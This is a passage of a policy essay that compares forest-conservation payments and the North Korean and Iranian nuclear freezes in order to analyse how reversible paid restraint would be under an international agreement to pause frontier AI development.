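| Loss of tree cover | Villages offered payment | Other villages |
|---|---|---|
| Per year during the programme | 2.8% | 6.0% |
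| Per year afterwards | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Total from 2011 to 2016 | 37.4% | 46.6% |

After payments stopped, owners went back to clearing at close to the rate in the other villages, but they did not clear the forest they had saved. The gap between the two groups grew from 4.9 to 9.2 percentage points, although the margin of error is wide enough that it may have stayed the same. The result also depends somewhat on the measure. The proportional difference in tree cover is statistically significant, but the difference in hectares per village is not significant once the analysis allows for earlier vegetation trends.

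By the end of 2016, the villages offered payment had 62.6 percent of their original tree cover, and the others had 53.4 percent. At a loss of 7.4 percent a year, the first group would fall to the second group's level in about two years. Two years of payments had therefore delayed the loss by roughly two years, while both groups continued to lose forest.

*Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation* (2023), a separate study of the same programme, found a similar result. It compared 268 former recipients and non-recipients. Recipients had cleared less during the programme. Four years after it ended, the two groups no longer differed in how much they cleared, but the earlier gains remained. The study calls this "weak permanence".

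Some economists had feared a worse outcome, that people who had protected forest out of conviction would stop protecting it once they got used to being paid. Vorlaufer et al. (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, looked for this effect long after the Ugandan payments had ended and did not find it.

### The Transamazon project

A project in the Brazilian state of Pará seems to tell the same story, but its evidence is weaker. IPAM, a Brazilian research and conservation organisation, offered yearly payments to 350 households near the Transamazon Highway, most of them small farmers who raised cattle and crops. A household could earn up to $725 a year, in quarterly instalments:

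- 30 percent for keeping at least half the property as forest
- 30 percent for protecting strips of forest along rivers
- 40 percent for farming without fire

IPAM also gave technical advice and free supplies to help families earn more from land they had already cleared.

Carrilho, Demarchi and colleagues (2022), in *Permanence of avoided deforestation in a Transamazon REDD+ initiative*, interviewed households in 2010, 2014 and 2019. Participation was not randomised, so they matched 52 participating households with similar ones among 46 in other communities and compared how the share of each farm under forest had changed. The families reported their own forest cover, and satellite data for 43 of the participants' farms agreed well with their answers.

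Between 2010 and 2014, participants kept forest on an extra 7.8 to 10.3 percent of their land, depending on the matching method, or 6 to 8 hectares on an average farm. The study found no significant difference in how much forest participants and the comparison group lost between 2014 and 2019. Carrilho and colleagues conclude that participants went back to clearing forest at the old rate after the project ended, but left the saved forest standing.

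The survey dates make that conclusion less certain. IPAM signed the contracts in 2013, but the 2014 interviews took place shortly before the first payment, so the early gain reflects the expectation of money. The payments then ran until 2017, so the period used to show what happened after they stopped includes about three years with payments and two without. If the payments had continued to work, the gain should have grown by 2017. Either the payments lost their effect, or families saved more forest until 2017 and then cleared it, and a survey in 2017 could have shown which.

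The margin of error is also wide. One estimate for 2014 to 2019 is that participants lost an extra 1.75 percent of their land's forest, with a range of about 9 points either way, so it remains possible that they cleared everything they had saved. The averages before matching even suggest that they did, because participants' lead in forest cover over the comparison group rose from 10 points in 2010 to 15 in 2014, then fell to 9 in 2019. Carrilho and colleagues relied on matching because the two groups differed from the start, but the unmatched averages are still a reason not to treat this case as a repeat of the Uganda case.

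Participants' sense of well-being rose during the project and fell afterwards. The lesson for donors in *What happens after conservation payments stop?* (Carrilho and Wunder, 2023) is that "you only get what you pay for, while you are paying".

### Where people kept the trees without payment

Payments can end safely if the land has become more profitable with trees on it than without them. If the forest earns its owner f a year, the condition becomes p + f ≥ rV + a. Once f is at least rV + a, the owner no longer needs the payment p.

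In the 2000s, a World Bank project in Colombia, Nicaragua and Costa Rica paid farmers for a few years to add trees and shrubs to their pastures, which can feed and shade cattle. Carrilho and colleagues summarise follow-up studies showing that in Quindío, Colombia, most of the new planting was still in place four years after the payments ended in 2008. Researchers confirmed this in 2016. In Costa Rica, where payments stopped in 2007, farmers had kept much of the new planting about nine years later. The results from Nicaragua were similar, but they come from comparing the same farms before and after, with no unpaid group.

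In these cases people did not return to their old practices or remove what they had planted, but the project had paid for an investment that benefited the farmer. When a payment for leaving forest alone ends, the owner has nothing new to live on. The World Bank's Uganda study warns against applying results from programmes that fund such investments to programmes that pay owners to leave forest alone. IPAM tried to combine both kinds of payment on the Transamazon Highway, and 27 of the 52 participants said they had not taken up any of the alternative activities.

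Ecuador's national programme, Socio Bosque, pays landowners to keep existing forest. It reduced yearly clearing on enrolled land in the Cuyabeno area by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points between 2011 and 2014. When public money ran short between 2015 and 2017, the government suspended payments to some owners. Carrilho and colleagues report that these owners continued to clear less than similar owners outside the programme, except on plots near roads or oil wells, where clearing returned to the rate on unenrolled land.

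The payment condition helps to explain the pattern. Far from a road, timber is expensive to move and farming earns little, so rV + a may be close to zero, and owners have little reason to clear even when payments are suspended. They may also have expected the payments to resume and wanted to stay eligible. Near a road, the payment was the main reason owners kept the forest. Forest that survives after payments end is therefore often the forest that needed them least, which makes it hard for the payer to choose where to pay.

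Carrilho and Wunder cite a study of Sumatra, in Indonesia, as an example of the worst outcome, in which people end up clearing more forest than if nobody had ever paid them. They suggest this could happen because recipients spend the money on chainsaws or more cattle, or lose their own wish to protect the forest.

### When the payer stops

Many of these payments ended because the payer ran out of money or changed its mind. IPAM suspended its project along the Transamazon Highway after the Amazon Fund refused to renew its grant. In Mexico, government-wide budget cuts reduced funding for the national payment programme from more than $50 million in 2016 to less than $16 million in 2017. The area that owners enrolled or renewed fell from almost 600,000 hectares to less than 170,000.

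When a legislature cancels a payment, p falls to zero for every owner in the programme on the same day, whereas most fires affect only some owners. Yearly payment protects the payer against an owner who breaks the deal, but it leaves the forest unprotected if the payer stops paying. An AI agreement paid in the same way would depend on a budget vote in the paying countries every year.

A payer can reduce this risk by setting aside a fund and paying owners from its returns. At a 4 percent return, paying $300 a hectare every year forever requires a fund of $7,500 a hectare. That is two and a half times the $3,000 lump sum that an owner with a 10 percent discount rate would value equally. But if the owner clears the forest, the payer still has the $7,500, whereas a lump sum would already have been spent.

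The Tropical Forest Forever Facility uses a version of this idea. Its payments are to come from the returns on an investment fund, so that forest countries do not depend on new donations every year, according to the Norwegian consultancy Vista Analyse (2025). This replaces the risk of a budget cut with the risk of poor returns. Investors are paid first, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes in *Brazil launches Tropical Forests Forever Facility to compensate countries for conservation*, and the facility reduces the payment per hectare if too little remains.

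A lower payment also weakens the penalty. When the payment is below $4 a hectare, the facility deducts 100 hectares' worth of payment for each hectare cleared, instead of $400. If the payment falls to $2, clearing a hectare costs the government $200. Governments would then have less reason to protect forest in a year of bad returns, even if crop prices were high.

A fund also has to raise money before it can pay anyone. BusinessGreen's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short* (2026) reports that after a year the facility had a board and was hosted by the World Bank but did not have enough money. In mid-November 2026, announced commitments were approaching $8 billion, about $2.1 billion short of the year's $10 billion target, according to EconoTimes' *Tropical Forest Forever Facility Faces $2.1 Billion Commitment Gap for 2026 Goal* (2026). Norway will sign an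 agreement and release its funds only if sponsor countries reach $10 billion by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility* (2026).

The TFFF, which is meant to be permanent, may also have depended on one country's election before it was fully financed. In *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026), Global Forest Coalition, a campaign group that opposes the facility, credits the victory of Brazil's President Lula with saving it for now.

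### From households to governments

Nearly all of this evidence concerns families and small landowners. The main exception is Guyana, where Norway paid the government for keeping deforestation low. Carrilho and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Roopsind and colleagues, which compared Guyana with a weighted combination of other countries chosen to resemble it. Between 2010 and 2015, Guyana lost 35 percent less tree cover than expected. The loss rose in 2016, right after the payments stopped.

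This fits the pattern of clearing resuming when payments stop. But we cannot tell from one year's rise whether Guyana returned to its old rate or began clearing the forest it had saved, and one country is a small sample. Many other things can also change in the year a payment ends, including the price of what people clear forest to produce.

The Ugandan owners' failure to catch up on cutting may not carry over to governments either. About a quarter of the owners had cut trees for emergencies or large expenses in the three years before the trial. A family that sells trees when a child falls ill or school fees are due will probably keep selling them as needs arise, even with two years of extra trees. A government can license a logging company to clear in one season all the forest spared over ten years, and a budget deficit may give it a reason to.

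The studies also measure averages. If one Ugandan owner in ten had cleared everything after the last payment, the village totals could have obscured it because they also included the other nine. When a payer has an agreement with only one government, no other participants can offset a reversal, and a change of president can alter the whole result.

The households could not bargain either. An owner with 2 hectares could only accept or refuse the $28, and threatening to cut more trees would not have raised the offer. A government with millions of hectares can issue logging permits shortly before its contract is due for renewal, then ask for more money to withdraw them. None of the trials could detect this behaviour, because no participant had enough forest to try it.

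The owners were not competing with one another either. A Ugandan farmer who waited two years to cut a tree could still sell it for much the same price, even if the neighbours had cut theirs first. A state that held back AI development while a rival resumed might lose far more by waiting than a year's payment was worth.

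## North Korea and Iran, two states rewarded for a freeze that kept the means to resume

Two nuclear agreements offer better evidence about governments. In 1994, the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and new power reactors if it stopped producing plutonium. In 2015, six powers and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions on Iran if it limited its enrichment of uranium. Both states kept much of what they needed to start again, and both later did.

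A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either is usually the hardest part of building one. Arms control specialists therefore estimate a state's resumption time, often called breakout time, which is how long it would need after deciding to resume to produce enough material for one weapon. This doesn't include the additional time needed to turn the material into a working weapon. Resumption time depends on the state's latent capability, meaning the equipment, material, knowledge and people it has kept.

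### What North Korea stopped, kept and received

North Korea had a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel to extract the plutonium. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October 1994, North Korea stopped running both, closed a plant that made fresh fuel, and stopped building two much larger reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, stayed to check the freeze, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002).

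The finished plants and their staff stayed in place, as did more than 8,000 used fuel rods in a pond beside the small reactor. US specialists helped pack the rods into 400 steel canisters, which took until June 2000, and inspectors fitted seals to show any tampering. Hecker (2004), in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, cites an estimate that the rods could yield 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. At 5 kilograms a weapon, that is enough for five or six. The payer got seals at the start, but North Korea did not have to finish dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete.

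In return, North Korea would receive two light-water reactors, a type whose fuel is harder to turn into weapons. Until the first was ready, it would also get heavy fuel oil, with 50,000 tons in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year from 1996 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The agreement set 2003 as the target for the reactors. In *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*, Albright and Higgins (2000) expected the first one in 2007, but neither was ever finished.

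### From the oil cut to separated plutonium

In October 2002, US officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. The consortium that supplied the oil then stopped deliveries, at US urging, and the freeze collapsed within weeks.

| Date | Event | Days after the oil halt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2002 | Consortium announces the halt in oil deliveries | 0 |
| 12 December | North Korea announces that it is lifting the freeze | 28 |
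| 21–24 December | It cuts the seals and disables the cameras at the reactor, fuel pond and plants | 37–40 |
| 26 December | It has moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor | 42 |
| 31 December | The last inspectors leave | 47 |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 57 |
| Mid-January | It starts reprocessing the used rods, by its own account | About 62 |
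| January or February | It restarts the reactor | 48–106 |
| End of June | It finishes reprocessing, by its own account | About 228 |

The figure for the fresh rods comes from PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). North Korean staff told Hecker that the reactor restarted in February, but the Congressional Research Service (2005) dates the restart to January.

If North Korea decided to resume on 12 December, it took about five weeks to begin reprocessing. If it then worked at a steady pace from mid-January to the end of June, it separated the first 5 kilograms in another four to five weeks, for a resumption time of nine or ten weeks. Making plutonium metal, the form a bomb needs, may have taken longer, because staff said they spent three months installing equipment for that step.

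These dates depend on North Korea's word, and it wanted the United States to believe it had a deterrent. Hecker visited in January 2004 and could not confirm the reprocessing, but the reactor was running, the pond was empty, and the reprocessing plant was in good repair. The staff's figures are also consistent with one another. At the capacity they claimed, 375 kilograms of uranium a day, 50 tonnes of fuel would take 133 days, well within the five and a half months they reported. Later evidence also supports the claim. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, and Nikitin (2013), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, put its separated plutonium at 30 to 50 kilograms.

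The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* had already forecast that North Korea could extract plutonium from the rods within weeks of reopening the plant. The staff had also kept their skills through eight idle years. Hecker found that they answered his questions about the chemistry very competently.

The unfinished reactors fared much worse. North Korean officials said that the larger one at Yongbyon, designed for ten times the electrical output of the small one, had been within a year of completion in 1994. Ten years later, Hecker saw cracked concrete and badly corroded steel, and judged that finishing it would take a major construction programme. The freeze had stopped the builders from finishing or maintaining the reactor, so it decayed without anyone removing or destroying it, and North Korea never completed it.

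### Who broke the Agreed Framework

In the American account, North Korea was the first to break the bargain, by secretly trying to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. US officials said that North Korea had admitted this when they confronted it. Kerr reports in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* that North Korea denied the admission and claimed to have said only that it would be entitled to nuclear weapons if the United States violated their agreement.

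North Korea blamed the United States. In its announcement of 12 December, excerpted by the Acronym Institute, it described the freeze as depending on the yearly supply of oil, which had stopped. North Korea also complained that President Bush had called it part of an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive nuclear attack. The Agreed Framework required the United States to give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The new reactors were also years late.

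Later evidence favours the American account of the enrichment, though not in every detail. A North Korean vice minister told Hecker's group in 2004 that the country had no enrichment equipment or scientists. In 2010, North Korea showed Hecker a working enrichment plant at Yongbyon. This makes the denial hard to believe, though it does not establish how far the programme had got by 2002. The freeze covered only the plutonium plants, but enrichment broke other promises that the Agreed Framework referred to, including a 1992 declaration with South Korea. Forest programmes would call this leakage, because the activity moved outside the area inspectors were watching.

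The oil cut was a poor remedy for that kind of breach. Inspectors could see that the freeze at Yongbyon was holding when the consortium stopped deliveries. By withholding all the oil over a suspected breach elsewhere, the consortium also lost the freeze.

The freeze was then difficult to restore. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* argues that recreating the situation of late 2002 might be impossible, since nobody outside the country could confirm what North Korea had done after the inspectors left. Meanwhile, North Korea offered to sell a freeze again. The vice minister told Hecker's group that the first step should be to freeze current activities, and warned that the arsenal could grow while the Americans delayed. North Korea shut the reactor again in 2007 under a new deal, but expelled the inspectors in 2009.

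### What eight years of freeze bought

Without the freeze, the small reactor would have produced about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 48 kilograms over eight years, enough for nine or ten weapons. North Korea could not make up this loss after it resumed, because the reactor still produced only about 6 kilograms a year. This is like a landowner who resumes clearing forest at the old rate but does not catch up on the clearing missed.

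The 25 to 30 kilograms in the used rods were different. The freeze delayed their use by eight years but did not prevent it.

The largest possible gain came from the two unfinished reactors. A CIA estimate from November 2002, published by the Federation of American Scientists, put their combined output at about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year if North Korea completed them. Albright and Higgins assumed that all three reactors could have been running by about 2000, producing a combined 210 to 280 kilograms a year. They projected a total of 2,600 to 3,500 kilograms by the end of 2010, enough for 500 to 700 weapons. Nikitin's estimate for early 2013 was less than 2 percent of that total.

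This is the best argument for the freeze, and most of the gain outlasted the payments. But the argument depends on a baseline nobody could observe. North Korea went through a famine in the 1990s and might have struggled to finish the reactors on time or run them at full capacity. Even if it would never have completed them without the freeze, the freeze still kept the small reactor idle for eight years.

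Critics can object that the plutonium total leaves out enriched uranium. The CIA concluded that North Korea had continued its weapons programme despite the freeze. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reports that the country had extended its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon by November 2026. The payments therefore bought a much smaller plutonium programme but did not keep North Korea from becoming nuclear-armed.

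### What left Iran and what stayed

The 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, dealt more extensively with nuclear material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent.

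- **Removed:** In December 2015, Iran shipped about 11,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It could keep only 300 kilograms, in the form of a gas compound enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. It also took out the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete.
- **Stored:** Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. It could enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, and kept about 1,000 more in place at Fordow, an underground site, without feeding them uranium. The other 13,000 or so went into storage in Iran under IAEA monitoring.
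- **Impossible to remove:** Iran's scientists still knew how to build centrifuges and enrich uranium, and the agreement allowed some research to continue.

In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted nuclear-related sanctions. Iran could sell more oil and use tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad. Most of the limits on enrichment would expire after 10 to 15 years.

The negotiators aimed for a resumption time of at least one year, up from the two or three months that US officials had estimated before the deal. They wanted enough time for inspectors to detect a breach and for governments to respond.

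A rough calculation shows how the limits produced that year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. One weapon takes about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent. Making it takes about 5,400 units if Iran starts from natural uranium, 1,500 if it starts from uranium at 3.67 percent, and only about 60 if it starts from 60 percent. Each of Iran's basic centrifuges does roughly 0.9 units a year, so

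resumption time in years ≈ work needed / (number of centrifuges × 0.9)

| Centrifuges running | From natural uranium | From ample uranium at 3.67% | From ample uranium at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | 14 months | 4 months | 5 days |
| 19,000 | 4 months | 1 month | 1–2 days |

These figures leave out the time needed to install or rearrange machines, an omission that matters most for the shortest figures. The 300 kilograms that Iran could keep reduce the 14 months to about 12, close to the target.

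Iran's breakout time was a year only because it both stored centrifuges and shipped out uranium. Either step alone would have left it at about four months.

The right-hand column shows why uranium enriched to 60 percent later alarmed governments. By that point, about 99 percent of the work of making weapons-grade material is done, so the number of centrifuges hardly matters.

### The US exit and Iran's response

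President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored US sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on enrichment. European governments tried to preserve Iran's trade, and Iran stayed within the limits for another year before abandoning them in stages.

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Announces that it will stop observing some limits |
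| July 2019 | Exceeds the 300-kilogram limit, then the 3.67 percent limit |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow |
| February 2020 | Has more than 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, about enough to enrich further for one weapon |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent |

Iran began feeding uranium into the centrifuges at Fordow within days of announcing that it would, because the machines were still in place. It had shipped low-enriched uranium abroad, and replacing enough of it for one weapon took about nine months. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the time Iran needed to produce enough fissile material for one bomb had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days.

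These dates reflect Iran's choices as well as its capability. North Korea rushed to reopen everything, whereas Iran moved slowly and said it would reverse its steps if sanctions relief returned. Iran could probably have rebuilt its stock faster if it had tried.

The evidence supports Iran's account of the order of events. The United States stopped meeting its commitments first, and Iran cited clauses that allowed it to reduce its own in response. Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, because its limits expired and it did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. He also argued that Iran had lied about earlier weapons research, citing documents Israel had seized.

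France, Britain and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, argued that Iran's enrichment to 60 percent went far beyond a proportionate response and had no credible civilian purpose. Iran replied that Europe had failed to deliver the promised trade, and it denies seeking nuclear weapons.

From January 2016 to the middle of 2019, about three and a half years, the agreement kept Iran roughly a year away from having enough uranium for a weapon. The roughly 10,000 centrifuges Iran was running before the deal could have done about 31,500 units of enrichment work in that time, enough for almost six weapons starting from natural uranium. The White House had also estimated that Iran's pre-deal stockpile was enough for eight to ten weapons, so even a short agreement removed a large amount of material.

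Opponents point out that Iran kept its centrifuges and received money it could spend on its armed forces. Supporters reply that Iran already had the centrifuges, and that without an agreement it would have had the uranium as well. It is sensible to judge the value of the year against what governments could have achieved without the deal, and later attempts to use force show how hard the alternative was.

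Iran also gained experience with enrichment to 60 percent and with faster centrifuges during its breach. During talks in 2022, US officials concluded that restoring the original limits would leave Iran well under a year from having enough material for a weapon. Iran could ship out the uranium again, but its engineers would keep what they had learned.

### Snapback

In 2015 the UN Security Council had set up a penalty known as "snapback". If any remaining party to the nuclear deal complained of serious non-compliance by Iran, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto usually blocks sanctions, but here any permanent member could restore them by vetoing that vote, and neither Russia nor China could use its veto to protect Iran.

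France, Britain and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the option expired. The sanctions returned a month later. Snapback ended a continuing benefit but could not recover money Iran had already earned, so it was weaker than a full clawback. It also came late, after the United States had restored its own, more damaging sanctions in 2018 and after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025.

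Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions on Iran were restored. They hold that the underlying resolution has expired, according to *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the two countries ended the Security Council's independent monitoring of the sanctions on 17 September 2026. A week earlier, the IAEA's board had voted to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance, according to Massoud (2026) in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. Snapback had bypassed the veto to restore the sanctions, but the veto still affected their enforcement.

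### Iran's uranium in late 2026

The bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, but not all its uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, since the agency counts about 42 kilograms per weapon. More than a year later, the agency could not establish the stock's size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

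Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, nor have they seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Nobody outside Iran can therefore estimate with confidence how long Iran would now take to resume.

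The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and a memorandum ended that war in June. The draft that US officials read to journalists would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). No full nuclear agreement followed. In mid-November, inspectors asked for access to the enriched uranium after noticing vehicles moving regularly near the tunnels where they believe Iran keeps it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). On 1 December, Trump announced that the United States no longer sought an agreement, according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

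The agreement and the bombing dealt with different parts of Iran's latent capability. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and inspectors knew what remained. The 2025 bombing wrecked the plants, but the attackers lost track of uranium that was much closer to weapons grade.

### How quickly each asset came back

| Asset | What happened to it | Time to bring it back |
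|---|---|---|
| Iran's centrifuges at Fordow | Left in place without uranium | Days |
| North Korea's used fuel and reprocessing plant | Sealed on site | About 5 weeks to start, and 9 or 10 to a weapon's worth |
| North Korea's small reactor | Shut down and sealed | 3–11 weeks |
| Iran's low-enriched uranium | Shipped abroad | About 9 months for a weapon's worth |
| North Korea's larger reactor at Yongbyon | Left unfinished | Never completed |

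North Korea and Iran resumed their nuclear programs fastest where what they needed had stayed in place and in working order. Cut seals alerted other countries that North Korea was resuming, but the seals delayed it only for as long as they took to cut. Removal caused a longer delay, though Iran could replace its uranium because it still had centrifuges. The delay was longest for equipment that North Korea had never finished. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same choice between sealing a state's hardware and moving it out of reach.

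A payer would prefer to remove the means to resume, but the state being paid has a reason to resist. Neither agreement gave North Korea or Iran a practical way to make the United States keep paying. Their main response to a missed payment was to resume, which they could do quickly only because they had kept the means. After two wars and the US withdrawal from the 2015 deal, Iran is less willing to give up its uranium than it was then. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled out sending the stock to another country under any deal with the United States.

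## What would count as a reversal in an AI agreement

Suppose a state accepts payment and promises not to train or deploy AI above an agreed level for some years. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and deployment means putting the finished model to use. Before anyone can tell whether the state has broken its promise, the two sides have to agree on how to measure the level. Negotiators with North Korea and Iran could define what they wanted to prevent in kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no such obvious unit.

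### Choosing the level

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, has drafted a treaty that would ban AI training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until it is safe to do so. It would rely mainly on shared fear and sanctions, but the paper suggests that benefits such as access to AI infrastructure could encourage other states to join.

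Their limit is low by current standards. According to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic, a leading US AI company, has disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations.

Inspectors can check an operation count from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but the same count produces more capability every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the operations needed for a given capability falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about four years and two months, a legal run of 10^24 operations would match the capability of a 2026 run of 10^26. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise concludes that a cap on computing would not pause development by itself. The draft treaty therefore also bans research towards superintelligence and restricts larger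 runs to techniques from an approved list.

Another option is to measure the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought this much better than counting operations alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

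But as Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A state could respect a loss limit and still make its models much more capable. An agreement would probably need a limit on the number of operations, which inspectors can check, and tests of the models to show when that limit should be lowered.

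### Breach and reversal

The payer is buying delay. Suppose a state that needs R₀ years to reach the forbidden level stops for F years, and needs R₁ years when it resumes. The payer has gained

delay = F + R₁ − R₀

A reversal in an AI agreement is the loss of delay that the payer has already paid for. If the resumption time has not changed, the payer keeps all F years of delay. If it has shrunk, the state catches up and some of that delay is lost.

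A breach is different from a reversal. A state that resumes development in year three of a five-year agreement breaches it, and the payer doesn't get the remaining years of restraint. The delay from the first years is reversed only to the extent that the state catches up to where it would have been without the agreement. A state can also resume lawfully after the agreement expires and still reverse much of the delay.

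Most AI reversals would be avoidable, because they would happen only if a government resumed AI development or failed to supervise its own companies. The closest equivalent to a wildfire is the theft of a model's weights by outsiders.

The harm from clearing forest is roughly proportional to the area cleared, but the harm from breaking an AI agreement may not be proportional to the size of the breach. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would threaten everyone. If so, the first one would cancel the benefit of all earlier restraint, unless people had used the time to make it safe.

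### What a paused state may still have

| Asset | Can the payer have it removed? | Can inspectors seal or monitor it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The state can delete them, but nobody can prove that no copy remains | They can monitor the large chip clusters that run them |
| Chips and data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Staff | No | They can interview staff and protect whistleblowers |
| Unpublished methods | No | They can check which methods large training runs use |

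A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A state that had trained a forbidden model before the freeze and kept a copy could deploy it as soon as it had chips free. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards inspectors would have to control the use of AI as well as its training.

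No agreement can recall model weights that developers have already published. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights are public, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). A payer therefore gains little by setting the capability level below what such models can already do.

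Chips are the easiest asset to control. The draft treaty requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. States could keep running existing models there, which Scher and colleagues concede shortens the resumption time. If states instead decommissioned their chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the use of AI that is already safe.

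Finke describes a stronger kind of seal, in which each state holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding the key. This could stop a state from resuming AI development, whereas the seals at Yongbyon only revealed that North Korea was resuming nuclear work. Finke does not assume that this system will exist.

People with the skills to contribute to the banned research are harder to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Inspectors can ask them what they are working on but cannot remove their knowledge. North Korea's plutonium chemists, for example, kept their skills through eight idle years.

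Even a written description of an unpublished method can be valuable. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

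The draft treaty is meant to stop new methods from appearing. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead proposes making all AI research public while delaying superintelligence until 2040. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that under this plan everyone could see roughly anything that any one AI researcher could see. Governments could then spot dangerous research and agree to ban it. No state would have a secret lead, but every paused state would receive every improvement, so the plan depends heavily on monitoring chips.

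### A worked resumption time

The time needed for a training run is

seconds = operations / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose a forbidden model takes 10^27 operations to train and the state has 50,000 chips, each delivering 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum speed. The training run would take 5×10^7 seconds, or about 579 days. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and the state gains access to these improvements during a two-year freeze, it would afterward need only a ninth of the operations, and the run would take about 64 days.

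Recent estimates change these inputs considerably. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that 10^26 operations may be enough for a very capable model, though one commenter in the forum thread argues that the company's strongest models probably used more. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the state's stock of chips grew at that rate, it would be about six times as large after two years.

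METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If methods also improved at twice the old pace, the yearly gain would be ninefold instead of threefold. This assumption is generous because METR measured overall progress at one company, and some of that progress may have come from using more chips.

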